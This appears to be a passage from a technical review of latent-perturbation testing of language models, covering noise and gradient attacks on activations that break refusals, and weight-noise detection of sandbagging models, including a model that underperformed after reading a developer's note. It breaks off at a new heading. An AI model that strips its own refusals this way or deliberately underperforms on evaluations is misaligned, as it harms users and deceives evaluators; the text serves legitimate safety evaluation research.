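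### Small pushes and activation plateaus

Equal values of $\varepsilon$ can still have different effects, partly because a model's response isn't proportional to the size of the perturbation. As a tester moves an early activation further in one direction, the final activation often barely moves at first, then starts to move steeply. Interpretability researchers call the range where it barely moves an activation plateau.

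To find the end of the plateau, Giglemiani and colleagues perturbed the last token of 10-token prompts near the start of GPT-2 and measured the distance between the clean and perturbed activations after the last layer. This distance rose most steeply after an average of 41 steps when they perturbed towards activations from other real prompts, and 52 steps when they perturbed towards random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations. These correspond to relative perturbation sizes of about 0.37 and 0.47. Each average is over 1,000 perturbations, with a standard deviation of about 10 steps, so the two groups overlap considerably.

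The effect of a perturbation also depends on the activation being perturbed. Giglemiani and colleagues found flatter plateaus around activations that the model had produced from text than around random points drawn to resemble them or synthetic activations assembled from the parts into which an interpretability tool splits real ones. A tester who measures robustness around artificial activations may therefore underestimate how well the model tolerates noise in normal use.

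A test can miss the edge of a plateau if its perturbation sizes are badly chosen. If they all fall below the edge, the model looks completely robust, and if they all fall above it, the tester sees only the damaged behaviour and can't tell where it began. Averaging across prompts can also hide the edge. If each of 100 prompts has an abrupt threshold but the thresholds differ, the average score declines smoothly, as if every answer had degraded gradually.

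The choice of measurement also affects how clearly a plateau appears. Giglemiani and colleagues used the distance between final activations because plots of KL divergence tended to obscure the plateaus. For a safety evaluation, the change in the answers matters more than either measure, because an answer can flip from refusal to compliance with only a small change in the probability of its first word.

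### Why some directions have more effect than others

A plateau can be much wider in one direction than in another. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim had planned to use one threshold for all directions, but the model's response, measured by KL divergence, differed by a factor of up to about 70 between the least and most responsive directions. Some directions never reached a common threshold and others crossed it after a tiny turn, so the researchers set a separate threshold for each pair of directions.

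A theory of how models store concepts predicts some of this variation. Models appear to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions for different concepts then can't all be perpendicular, so an active concept creates a little noise along the directions of many others. To compute reliably, a model would have to damp this noise while letting real signals through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction.

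They tested for it by rotating activations after an early layer, usually layer 2, and measuring the response at the second-to-last layer. For each direction they found the angle at which the response crosses the threshold, the plateau-breaking angle. Many of their directions were "contrastive": the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then compared pairs of directions, such as wealth and gender, with mixtures of the two. They describe the edge of the plateau with the equation

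$$\left(\frac{s_1}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{s_2}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the breaking angles for each direction alone, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the amounts of the two directions in a mixture that just reaches the edge, as fractions of the activation's length. If $p = 2$, only the overall length counts once each direction has been scaled by its own breaking angle, and a mixture gets no special treatment. If $p$ is greater than 2, the model tolerates a longer push along a mixture than along either direction by itself, as error correction would predict.

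In Gemma-2-9B, the median value of $p$ was 2.30 over 318 pairs of contrastive directions. It was 2.16 for directions that an algorithm found by searching for large effects, and 2.19 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into parts meant to be interpretable. Three kinds of control directions had medians between 1.97 and 2.02. The result for contrastive directions held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. It also held with vector addition instead of rotation, with perturbations at deeper layers, and with KL divergence as the measure.

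An exponent of 2.3 has only a small effect in practice. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as long as a pure one to break the plateau, which is about 5% longer when $p = 2.3$. The effect grows with the number of directions. If the same formula held for a push spread evenly over 4,096 equally sensitive, perpendicular directions, the push would have to be about 1.7 times as long. The true exponent may be higher, because the contrastive directions probably match the model's concepts only approximately. In a small artificial network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found exponents of 3 to 3.4, which fell towards 2 as they turned the directions away from those features.

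The plateaus might come from a general robustness the model acquired in training rather than from error correction. A preliminary search for directions with a high $p$ also found some that don't otherwise behave like concepts, so a high exponent doesn't identify a concept. A tester can use the measured differences in sensitivity without resolving these questions. Surviving random noise at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ is weak evidence that a model would survive a perturbation of the same size in a meaningful direction.

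The choice of random control matters for the same reason. A direction drawn at random is usually unlike the differences between real activations. To get a closer match, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim averaged the activation differences from 30 random pairs of prompts. The result has roughly the same spread as real activations, but no concept links the pairs. If a steering vector has more effect than this control at the same size, the tester has better grounds for attributing the effect to the vector's meaning.

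Interventions on larger models show the same dependence on direction. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in their original wording but incorrectly when reworded. The researchers took the difference between the original and reworded runs at the output of one late attention component and used it to correct the reworded run. This restored the right answer in 13 of 27 failures, while random directions of matched size did so in none of 108 attempts. An earlier version of the procedure had shown no clear benefit, but they finalized the revised version before testing it on 250 new questions.

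In a follow-up with the answer options in different orders, the matching difference repaired 16 of 37 failures. Differences taken from other questions with the same correct letter repaired 10 of 148, and random directions again repaired none. All the corrections had matched lengths, so the size of the change can't explain the gap in repair rates.

### How later layers damp or amplify a push

A push also changes as it passes through the remaining layers. Hu and colleagues measure this as the ratio of the difference between two runs at a later layer $b$ to the difference at an earlier layer $a$:

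$$G = \frac{\lVert\delta_b\rVert}{\lVert\delta_a\rVert}$$

If $G$ is below 1, the layers in between have shrunk the difference, and if it is above 1, they have enlarged it. Because $G$ compares absolute lengths, it can be misleading when the stream itself grows. For example, if the difference becomes 1.5 times as long while the stream doubles in length, $G$ is 1.5, but the difference has shrunk by a quarter relative to the stream.

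Hu and colleagues used the ratio, the initial size of the difference, and the model's margin to predict which rewordings would turn a right answer into a wrong one. The margin is the gap between the scores of the correct option and its closest rival in the clean run. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.953 for Qwen3-32B and 0.910 for Gemma 4 31B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of this predictive power comes from the margin, which alone reached 0.869 for Qwen. A robustness test should therefore record the margin of each clean answer, because the same perturbation can change an answer with a narrow margin and leave one with a wide margin unchanged.

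Two pushes with the same $G$ can still have opposite effects. Hu and colleagues split the later difference into a part along the original one and a part $r$ perpendicular to it:

$$\delta_b = (1+q)\,\delta_a + r$$

Reversing the sign of $r$ doesn't change the length of $\delta_b$, so $G$ stays the same. But if the score for the correct answer depends on the direction of $r$, then $r$ and $-r$ change that score in opposite directions. Measuring how much each layer shrinks or enlarges a perturbation can therefore help in choosing layers, but it can't replace scoring the answers.

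In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found damping in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They added vectors for concepts such as "origami" to the activations and compared the perturbed and clean streams in later layers. The streams became more similar again, and the component of their difference along the added vector decayed exponentially. They conclude that the network actively reduces perturbations.

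The growing similarity is weak evidence that layers remove the perturbation, because it would happen even if they didn't. If a stream has length 10 and a perpendicular perturbation has length 5, the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed streams is 0.89. If the stream grows to length 50 and the perturbation stays the same, the similarity rises to 0.995. The shrinking component is better evidence, since Hahami and colleagues measured it in absolute terms, but a layer may have converted the perturbation into a change in another direction instead of removing it.

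Another of their experiments suggests that a perturbation can keep influencing the model even as the added vector fades. They perturbed one sentence out of five at layer 2 and asked the model which one it was, then converted the stream at each layer directly into scores for the possible answers. Chance accuracy was 20%. Measured from these scores, accuracy rose from 28% at layer 4 to 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, while the added vector faded.

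Hahami and colleagues also gave every layer a perturbation of the same absolute size. In a version with ten sentences, accuracy reached 88% with a vector of length 5 at layer 2, and fell to the chance level of 10% or below at layers 11 to 20. They attribute this to damping and to the small number of remaining layers. But the residual stream vector may also be longer at layer 20, which would make a perturbation of length 5 relatively smaller there. They tested lengths up to 20, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the stream vector could have grown by more than a factor of four. Repeating the test with the same $\varepsilon$ at each layer would distinguish between these explanations.

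The choice of layer can change the direction of an effect. In the same study, perturbing layer 0 made the model more likely to answer "yes" to factual questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether the Earth is flat. On average, the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" moved by 1.66 towards "yes". At layer 30, perturbations of the same absolute sizes moved it by 0.39 towards "no". Averaging the results over layers would partly cancel the two effects.

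Vision models have their own patterns of damping and amplification. *The Shape of Noise* (ICML 2026) introduces a framework for tracking how a model's layers respond to corrupted images and for injecting perturbations at intermediate layers. The patterns depend on the architecture, and standard benchmarks such as CIFAR-10-C, which average a model's errors over many kinds of image corruption, don't reveal them.

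### Which layer is responsible?

Testers often want to perturb the layers that matter most for a failure, but a layer can matter in several ways. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) compared three of them. They added typos, scanning errors and similar noise to the text of questions instead of perturbing activations directly. They measured each layer's sensitivity as how far the damaged text moved its activations. They measured its causal importance by patching in the clean activation at that layer and counting how many wrong answers became right. For repair, they trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, in windows of five layers and checked which window improved accuracy on damaged text.

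These measures pointed to different layers. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, the two models where the patching method was most reliable, the correlation across layers between sensitivity and causal importance was between −0.72 and −0.88. In Llama, patching helped most at layer 1 and had stopped helping after layer 8, while the difference between clean and damaged runs kept growing towards the output. The difference is large in the late layers because the error has already spread by then. The Phi-3.5 result is harder to explain, because in that model the difference is largest near the input, where patching also worked best.

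The statistical evidence is weak, as Labiosa and colleagues acknowledge. Neighbouring layers are so similar that a whole model provides only about three to five independent data points. In Gemma-2-9B the correlation was positive, at 0.39, but the patching method failed its reliability check on that model.

Adapters at the layers that patching had identified tended to do harm, which fits Hase and colleagues' result that patching is a poor guide to where to edit a model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the worst window was layers 8 to 11, where an adapter lowered accuracy on maths problems by 7.8 percentage points. Labiosa and colleagues found that an early adapter also disturbs how every later layer processes undamaged text. The deepest window was usually the safest, although the gains there were small.

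The comparison between models also shows that a large change in a model's internal representations does not necessarily mean the model fails. New kinds of typing errors changed Llama-3-8B's final layer about four to five times as much as Phi-3.5's, yet Llama kept 87 to 90% of its correct answers, while Phi kept 60 to 72%.

Labiosa and colleagues found two patterns in how the difference changes with depth. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, it starts large and shrinks by roughly a fifth to three fifths before the final layer. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, it starts small and builds up, with hardly any recovery for most kinds of damage. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the difference built up more in larger models. Its average in the deepest third of the layers was 1.6 times its average in the shallowest third for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.9 times for the one with 7 billion and 4.1 times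 for the one with 14 billion. A layer that works well for testing a small model may therefore be a poor choice for a larger model in the same family.

### Choosing layers and comparing models of different depth

For a general test of fragility, the evidence favours perturbing several layers spread across the whole model. No single measurement reliably identifies the layer where a perturbation will do the most harm, and perturbing only early layers would miss weaknesses in later ones. A steering vector is tied to one layer, but the tester can also try it at neighbouring layers to see how much the result depends on the choice of layer.

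The same layer number can refer to different depths in different models. Layer 20 is 71% of the way through Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, but only 25% of the way through Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80. The common solution is to choose layers by relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Testing at 25%, 50% and 75% would mean layers 7, 14 and 21 in Qwen and layers 20, 40 and 60 in Llama. This also gives both models the same number of tests, whereas testing every layer would give the deeper model more chances to fail.

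Relative depth is still only a rough way to match layers across models. Hu and colleagues looked for the range of layers that best predicted failures and chose layers 52 to 54 of 64 in Qwen3-32B (81 to 84% of the depth) and layers 38 to 45 of 60 in Gemma 4 31B (63 to 75%). A test at 82% depth in both models would have missed Gemma's range. The boundaries are coarse, though, because they measured only seven layers in each model. Chan and colleagues left out one of their layer-by-layer comparisons between GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, partly because the layer counts differ.

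Two models perturbed at the same relative depth can also have different numbers of layers left. At the halfway point, the Qwen model above has 14 layers left and the Llama model has 40. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus become more pronounced as the number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement increases, so the Llama model might withstand a larger perturbation simply because more layers follow it. A second comparison with 14 layers left in each model would test this, with the Qwen model perturbed after layer 14 and the Llama model after layer 66. If one model is more robust in both comparisons, the difference in depth is a less likely explanation.

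At each chosen layer, the tester should measure the typical activation length on ordinary prompts, then use perturbation sizes relative to that length that span the likely edge of the plateau, such as 0.03, 0.06, 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Recording the KL divergence on neutral text at each size takes only one pass over a fixed passage and helps interpret the results. If one model tolerates twice the $\varepsilon$ of another before it starts complying with harmful requests, but both start complying at the same KL divergence, the more tolerant model is better at damping perturbations in general, and its refusals are no sturdier than the rest of its behaviour.

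## Testing with random noise

Adding random noise to a model's activations tests whether a behaviour, such as a refusal, survives untargeted changes. The tester doesn't need to know how the model produces the behaviour or where it might be weak. Each draw of noise moves the activations in a random direction, so the share of draws that break the behaviour estimates the share of all directions that would break it with noise of that size.

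A few draws can easily miss a rare weakness. If a share $p$ of directions breaks a refusal, the chance that $n$ draws all miss these directions is $(1-p)^n$. With 12 draws and $p = 0.22$, this is about 5%. A refusal that holds under 12 random draws could still fail in about a fifth of all directions.

Noise also barely moves an activation along any one direction. In $d$ dimensions, a random vector $\delta$ has a typical component of only $\lVert\delta\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ along a direction chosen in advance, which is 1/64 of its length for $d = 4{,}096$. Noise as long as the activation itself therefore typically moves the activation by only about 1.6% of its length along a direction that makes the model comply, whereas Jiang and colleagues pushed by 6% along such a direction. If noise breaks a refusal, general disruption is a more likely cause than movement along that direction.

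### Noise at every layer

Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added Gaussian noise to the input of every layer, drawing it afresh for each token and each pass. They gave harmful requests to open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Yi families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, graded the results. For each model they compared clean runs with six noise levels, using 12 random seeds. Seven of the models gave these results:

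| Model | Range of σ | Unsafe answers without noise | Highest average with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 0.10–0.20 | 5% | 31% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 0.02–0.08 | 6% | 26% |
| Gemma-2 27B IT | 0.90–1.0 | 2% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 0.005–0.0075 | 2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 0.007–0.0095 | 1% | 31% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 0.002–0.0035 | 12% | 26% |
| Yi 1.5 6B Chat | 0.002–0.010 | 30% | 35% |

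The abstract reports that harmful output rose by "up to 27%", meaning percentage points. This figure matches the result for Gemma 2B IT, whose rate of unsafe answers rose by 26.4 points, to about six times its original level. The rates for both Llama models rose by about 30 points at their highest noise level, but Shahani and Scheutz used lower levels in their statistical comparisons for those models.

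The researchers picked the range of σ by hand for each model. They first did single runs with σ at several orders of magnitude, then narrowed the range to values that changed the score significantly but left the text readable. The highest σ for Gemma-2 27B is nearly 300 times the highest for Qwen2 7B.

A noise range had to produce a significant change to be chosen, so the low p-values (below 0.001 for six of the seven models) show only that the effect repeats across seeds. They don't show what share of possible noise levels would break refusals without breaking the model.

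The hand-picked ranges also make it impossible to rank the models. Shahani and Scheutz describe Gemma-2 27B as much more robust than the smaller Gemma models, but σ isn't adjusted for the size of the activations. Gemma models multiply each embedding by the square root of its number of entries (about 45 for Gemma 2B) before the first layer, and Llama models don't. The noise reaches the embeddings first, so the same σ can be a far smaller relative change in Gemma. This could explain much of why Gemma 2B required a σ about 27 times Llama-3 8B's to reach a similar rate of unsafe answers.

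Two other models gave few refusals even without noise, so noise could not reduce their refusals by much. Without noise, Mistral 7B gave unsafe answers to 70% of the requests, and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1 did so for 71%.

Qwen2.5-7B was the only model whose refusals the noise didn't break. As the noise increased, its answers went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty ones. Shahani and Scheutz suspect this is because its developers trained it using reinforcement learning with a reward for harmlessness. That is a guess based on one model, and Qwen2.5 also has a modified architecture and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, compared with 7 trillion for Qwen2. Noise at a single layer does break its refusals.

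### Noise at one layer at a time

*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* uses the Activation Steering Attack to add random noise to a model's activations. The 2025 version tests 12 open models on 100 harmful requests. For each request, the model generates a separate answer for each of its layers, with noise added only to that layer. The 12 models have 432 layers in total, so the attack produces 43,200 answers. The noise always has the same magnitude as the activation it is added to (ε = 1).

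Let $A_i^{(l)}$ be 1 if the attack on request $i$ succeeds at layer $l$ and 0 if it fails, and let $N$ be the number of requests. The preprint defines three success rates:

$$\text{layer rate}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i^{(l)}$$

$$\text{worst-layer rate} = \max_l \; \text{layer rate}(l)$$

$$\text{any-layer rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_l A_i^{(l)}$$

The worst-layer and any-layer failure rates can differ widely. If noise at each of four layers causes failures on a different 25 of 100 requests, the worst-layer rate is 0.25 and the any-layer rate is 1.00.

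| Model | Noise, any layer | Noise, worst layer | Gradient, any layer | Gradient, worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

The worst-layer rate is more informative here because the any-layer rate gives each request 28 or 32 chances to fail and is close to its maximum under both attacks.

Qwen2.5 was no harder to break than Llama, so its apparent immunity to Shahani and Scheutz's noise is probably due more to their method than to the model. Noise with a fixed σ is usually largest relative to the activations in the early layers, so in Qwen2.5 it may garble the input at a σ too small to disturb refusals in later layers. Running both methods on Qwen2.5 with the same requests and grader would test this.

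The gradient variant replaces the random direction with one calculated from the model. The attacker appends a compliant opening to the request and computes the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is low when the model finds that opening probable. The gradient $\nabla_h \mathcal{L}$ gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each entry of the activation. The attack keeps only the signs of these entries and rescales the result to the same length as the noise:

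$$\delta = \text{sign}(\nabla_h \mathcal{L})$$

This takes one gradient calculation per request and layer, with no further search. Changing the target text from a compliant opening to a refusal lowered the worst-layer rate from 0.74 to 0.28 in Qwen and from 0.82 to 0.49 in Llama, even though the perturbation was the same size.

The formula adds the gradient of the loss, although a small step in that direction should make the compliant opening less probable. Either the code reverses the sign, or the perturbation, which is as long as the activation, is too large for the gradient to predict its effect. Neither explanation changes the success rates, but those rates are weak evidence for the preprint's claim that the gradient works because it points towards behaviour that safety training had suppressed.

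The gap between noise and gradient is also uncertain because the main results use a single random seed. In a check with three seeds on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the worst-layer rates were 0.42, 0.56 and 0.65. The main results use the seed that gave 0.42, so an average seed would have come closer to the gradient's 0.82. The any-layer rate varied much less, from 0.92 to 0.98.

The successful attacks on eight of the models make up ASABench, a collection of 4,862 cases. In each case, a judge model confirmed that the clean answer was safe and the perturbed answer unsafe. About 16% of the 29,600 attacks on the eight models' 296 layers ended up in the collection. ASABench can help a developer check whether a known weakness has gone away, but it can't show how often noise breaks a model because it contains only successful attacks.

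In the preprint, six models were fine-tuned on 60% of the ASABench cases while noise disturbed their weak layers, then tested on the rest. The worst-layer rate fell from 0.36 to 0.13 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 0.35 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The worst layer also moved, from layer 14 to 19 in Qwen and from 17 to 14 in Llama.

In *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, the peer-reviewed version of the study, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) present this movement of the worst layer as one of their main findings. A developer who retested only the layer that was worst before training would overestimate the benefit of the training. They also found that some requests are vulnerable at layers throughout the model. If so, testing a request at all 28 layers amounts to far fewer than 28 independent tests.

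### Broken refusals or a broken model?

Noise strong enough to stop a refusal can also make a model write nonsense, which graders may misread. A grader that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" counts any text without them as compliance, including gibberish. Shahani and Scheutz acknowledge that Llama Guard 2 may label incoherent text as harmful. By contrast, the judge in the Activation Steering Attack, an open model called QwQ-32B, was instructed to count irrelevant or nonsensical answers as safe if they could do no harm.

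Grader error can therefore raise or lower the measured rate of unsafe answers. In Qwen2 7B, unsafe answers rose to 26% at σ = 0.00325 and then fell to 19% at σ = 0.0035. The stronger noise probably made some answers too garbled for Llama Guard 2 to detect anything harmful in them, rather than restoring the model's refusals.

Even on ordinary text, the judges make many mistakes. When people labelled 100 answers from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, QwQ-32B agreed with them on 79%, DeepSeek-v3 on 69% and GPT-4 on 62%. False alarms raise the any-layer rate most, because a single one at any layer counts as a success.

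A coherence score separates harmful answers from nonsense. A second grader judges only whether each answer is readable and relevant. Suppose the safety grader marks 2 of 100 clean answers and 30 of 100 perturbed answers as unsafe. The second grader finds 60 of the perturbed answers coherent, including 12 of the 30 unsafe ones. The noise then produced 12 usable harmful answers instead of 30. The tester can also report that 12 of the 60 coherent answers were harmful, which measures how often the model complied when it could still write properly.

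The tester can also measure the safety grader's error by running harmless requests under the same noise. Almost every "unsafe" verdict on those answers is a false alarm. If the grader flags 10 of 100 answers to harmless requests, a similar share of its verdicts on harmful requests may be wrong.

A capability check is still necessary because a damaged model can write fluently but answer incorrectly. If unsafe answers rise from 2% to 12% while accuracy on neutral questions falls only from 70% to 68%, refusals are more fragile than the model's other abilities. If accuracy falls to 30%, the noise has damaged the model generally, and the lost refusals may be only one result of that damage.

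Neither study of refusals did all of this. Shahani and Scheutz chose noise levels that left the text readable and checked answers by hand, but they report no coherence score. The 2025 version of the Activation Steering Attack study reports perplexity, but that is a poor measure of coherence, because a model that endlessly repeats one phrase can score very well. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* also tests maths and common sense, but only on the retrained models without noise, so these tests don't show how the attack affects a model's abilities. TamperBench's limit on lost accuracy would have suited both studies.

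Shahani and Scheutz did test maths under noise, though not on the models whose refusals they tested. They gave DeepSeek's R1-trained Llama model 15 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, and ran each noise level five times. This model has the same architecture as Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, so their results for the two can go side by side:

| σ | Correct AIME answers out of 15 (R1-trained Llama) | Unsafe answers (Llama-3.1 8B Instruct) |
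|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1% |
| 0.007 | 1.8 | 2% |
| 0.008 | 0.8 | 9% |
| 0.009 | 1.4 | 22% |

Shahani and Scheutz conclude that reasoning remains "largely intact", meaning that the model still set up equations and chose sensible steps, though it made more arithmetic errors. But the number of correct answers more than halved at a noise level where refusals had hardly changed. The comparison is rough because the two models had different training and the test has only 15 problems, 10 of which the model failed to finish within the length limit even without noise. Still, these figures are no evidence that noise removes refusals and spares reasoning.

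Another of their maths experiments has a similar problem. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B on 70 to 7,000 different grade-school maths examples, repeated up to ten times. Under strong noise, the resulting models mostly scored similarly. From this, they conclude in the abstract that deeper safety fine-tuning gives no extra protection. But they tested maths, not safety, and the scores would also converge if strong noise destroyed every model's ability to do arithmetic.

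### When noise raises a score

Noise usually lowers a model's score on a capability test. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) looked for cases where noise raises the score, which they treated as a sign of sandbagging. They presented the work at NeurIPS in 2025.

They add noise to the weights, not to the activations. Changing the weights does shift the activations too. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and the tester adds a noise matrix $E$, the output becomes

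$$(W + E)\,x = Wx + Ex, \qquad \lVert Ex\rVert \approx \sigma\sqrt{d_{\text{out}}}\,\lVert x\rVert$$

where $d_{\text{out}}$ is the number of entries in the output. The shift $Ex$ grows with the input, and the same $E$ acts on every token and every question until the tester removes it. Shahani and Scheutz's noise, by contrast, changes at every token and has the same size whatever the input.

Tice and colleagues reason that a sandbagging model has to do two things: work out the answer and hold it back. Random damage may disrupt the second before the first. Suppose a model would get 75% of questions right but holds back to 25%. Noise lowers its true ability to 65% and stops it from holding back on 70% of questions. Its score becomes

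$$0.7 \times 0.65 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.53$$

so it has roughly doubled. More noise eventually destroys the ability as well, and the score falls again. An honest model isn't holding anything back, so its score should only fall.

To measure the rise, Tice and colleagues raise σ from 0 to 0.01 in 100 steps and run the benchmark at each step. They divide the best score $m$ by the score without noise $b$:

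$$\varphi = \frac{m}{b}$$

They repeat the sweep with five random seeds and keep the highest ratio, so one test of a model takes about 500 benchmark runs.

They tried this on three types of sandbagging. Some models had instructions to answer badly. Others were password-locked, or fine-tuned to answer well only if the prompt contained a password. In the third type, Mistral Large had instructions to do its best but came across a developer's note saying that a high score in arithmetic would prevent its deployment.

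The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for honest models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging ones. Honest models' ratios can rise slightly above 1 because the method picks the best of many noisy scores. A simple classifier using only the ratio distinguished the two groups with 96% accuracy on models held out of training. With one seed instead of five, its accuracy was 85%. The sandbagging model's ratio exceeded the highest ratio of its honest counterpart in 82% of single-seed sweeps, but in only 61% for Llama-3-8B.

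Nonsensical answers are less of a problem for this test than for tests of refusals, because the benchmark counts them as wrong, but random guessing can still be misleading. On a set of school science questions, Phi-3-medium's best score with noise was 10.3 times its score without noise. No score can exceed 100%, so its score without noise must have been below 10%, whereas guessing among four options gives about 25%. Noise that only scrambled its answers would therefore have raised the score to more than 2.5 times its original value without revealing any knowledge. A tester should check that the best score is well above chance, not just above the score without noise.

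Guessing can't explain the result for Mistral Large, which had to write out answers to maths problems. Its score rose from 67% to 100% in two of the noised copies, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the developer's note. This is the most realistic case in the study, but it used only 30 problems, and the underperformance was sensitive to the prompt's wording. When Tice and colleagues removed a remark that someone was monitoring the answers, the model stopped underperforming even without noise.

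No single noise level worked for every model. The most effective σ was 0.0004 for Mistral-7B and 0.0012 for Llama-3-8B on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and 0.0052 for a password-locked DeepSeek model on maths problems. An evaluator who doesn't know the right level in advance has to test the whole range. Drawing more noise vectors at the best σ kept raising the top score, up to the limit of 100 draws, but Tice and colleagues found no consistent rate of improvement across models.

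A rise shows that something other than ability was limiting the score, but it also doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging. WMDP, one of the benchmarks, tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A safety-trained model that declined some of these questions could score higher if noise stopped it from refusing. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities would want to know about the hidden ability whether the model was sandbagging or refusing, but it would be wrong to call a model deceptive for refusing.

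The closest thing to an independent test is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. It describes a contest between two teams. One team trained five versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Two were password-locked sandbaggers, and the other three were honest but had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives. The other team had to find the sandbaggers. It classified only one of the five models correctly at first, and two once it could use training.

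The detecting team didn't use noise during the contest. Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They say it "showed promise", but they found no strong evidence that the team would have won with it. They also warn that success on models whose status is known is weak evidence that a method would work in a blind test. Noise hasn't yet been shown to detect sandbagging in a blind test against people trying to defeat it.

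Fine-tuning did better in that comparison. Training on a single correct answer from the evaluation restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was more reliable at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Noise needs no correct answers, and Tice and colleagues recommend it for evaluations where nobody can supply them.

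## Searching for the worst perturbation within a limit

Random noise shows how a model copes with typical disturbances. To find the worst case, a tester has to search for the perturbation that maximises a loss while staying within a length limit:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}(h+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert \le r, \qquad r = \varepsilon\,\lVert h\rVert$$

Here $h$ is the clean activation, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ rises as the model's behaviour gets worse by the tester's standard. If the activation has length 50 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.06, the search covers every perturbation up to length 3.

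The gradient $g$ of the loss makes this feasible because it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Over short distances, a push of length $r$ along the gradient raises the loss by about $r\lVert g\rVert$. In 4,096 dimensions, a random push of the same length typically has only 1/64 of that effect, because little of it lies along the gradient. This helps explain why Jiang and colleagues' search did much more damage than random perturbations of the same size.

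### Projected gradient ascent

The standard method is projected gradient ascent. Papers often call it projected gradient descent, or PGD, because maximising a loss is the same as minimising its negative. On embeddings, it works as follows:

1. The tester converts the prompt into embeddings and adds a small random $\delta$ within the limit.
2. The model processes the result, and the tester calculates the loss.
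3. Backpropagation, the calculation that training also uses, gives the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$. The weights stay fixed.
4. The tester moves $\delta$ a short distance $\eta$ along the gradient.
5. If $\delta$ is now longer than $r$, the tester shrinks it to length $r$ without changing its direction. This is the projection.
6. After many rounds of steps 2 to 5, the model answers with the best $\delta$ in place, and the grader scores the answer as usual.

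Steps 4 and 5 together are

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_r\!\left(\delta + \eta\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right), \qquad \Pi_r(v) = v \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{r}{\lVert v\rVert}\right)$$

Suppose $r = 1$ and $\delta = (0.6, 0.8)$, which already has length 1. A step of 0.5 along $(0, 1)$ gives $(0.6, 1.3)$, with length 1.43. The projection scales this back to length 1, giving $(0.42, 0.91)$, which points more towards the second axis than the original $\delta$ did.

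The same loop works on hidden activations. If the tester perturbs the residual stream after layer 15, each round needs to rerun only the later layers.

A prompt has many tokens, so the tester also has to decide whether the limit applies to each token or to all of them together. If each of 100 tokens can receive a perturbation of length $r$, the whole perturbation can have length $10r$. If the limit covers all tokens together, the search can put the whole perturbation on one token. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed the prompt tokens at four layers spread through the model, with a separate limit at each layer, which allows much more perturbation than the same limit at a single layer.

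A limit on the perturbation's length still allows the search to push a few entries of the activations to values the model never produces. Casper, Schulze and colleagues therefore kept every entry within the range of the unperturbed activations in the same batch (*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, 2024).

The loss depends on whether the search is untargeted or targeted. An untargeted search makes the desired behaviour, such as a refusal, less probable, but it can do this by turning the answer into nonsense. A targeted search makes a particular unwanted behaviour more probable. In both cases the loss is only a proxy for the evaluation score, because it measures the probability of a reference text and not the quality of the answer the model writes. The tester should report the graded answers and use the loss only to guide the search.

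### Why prompts are harder to search

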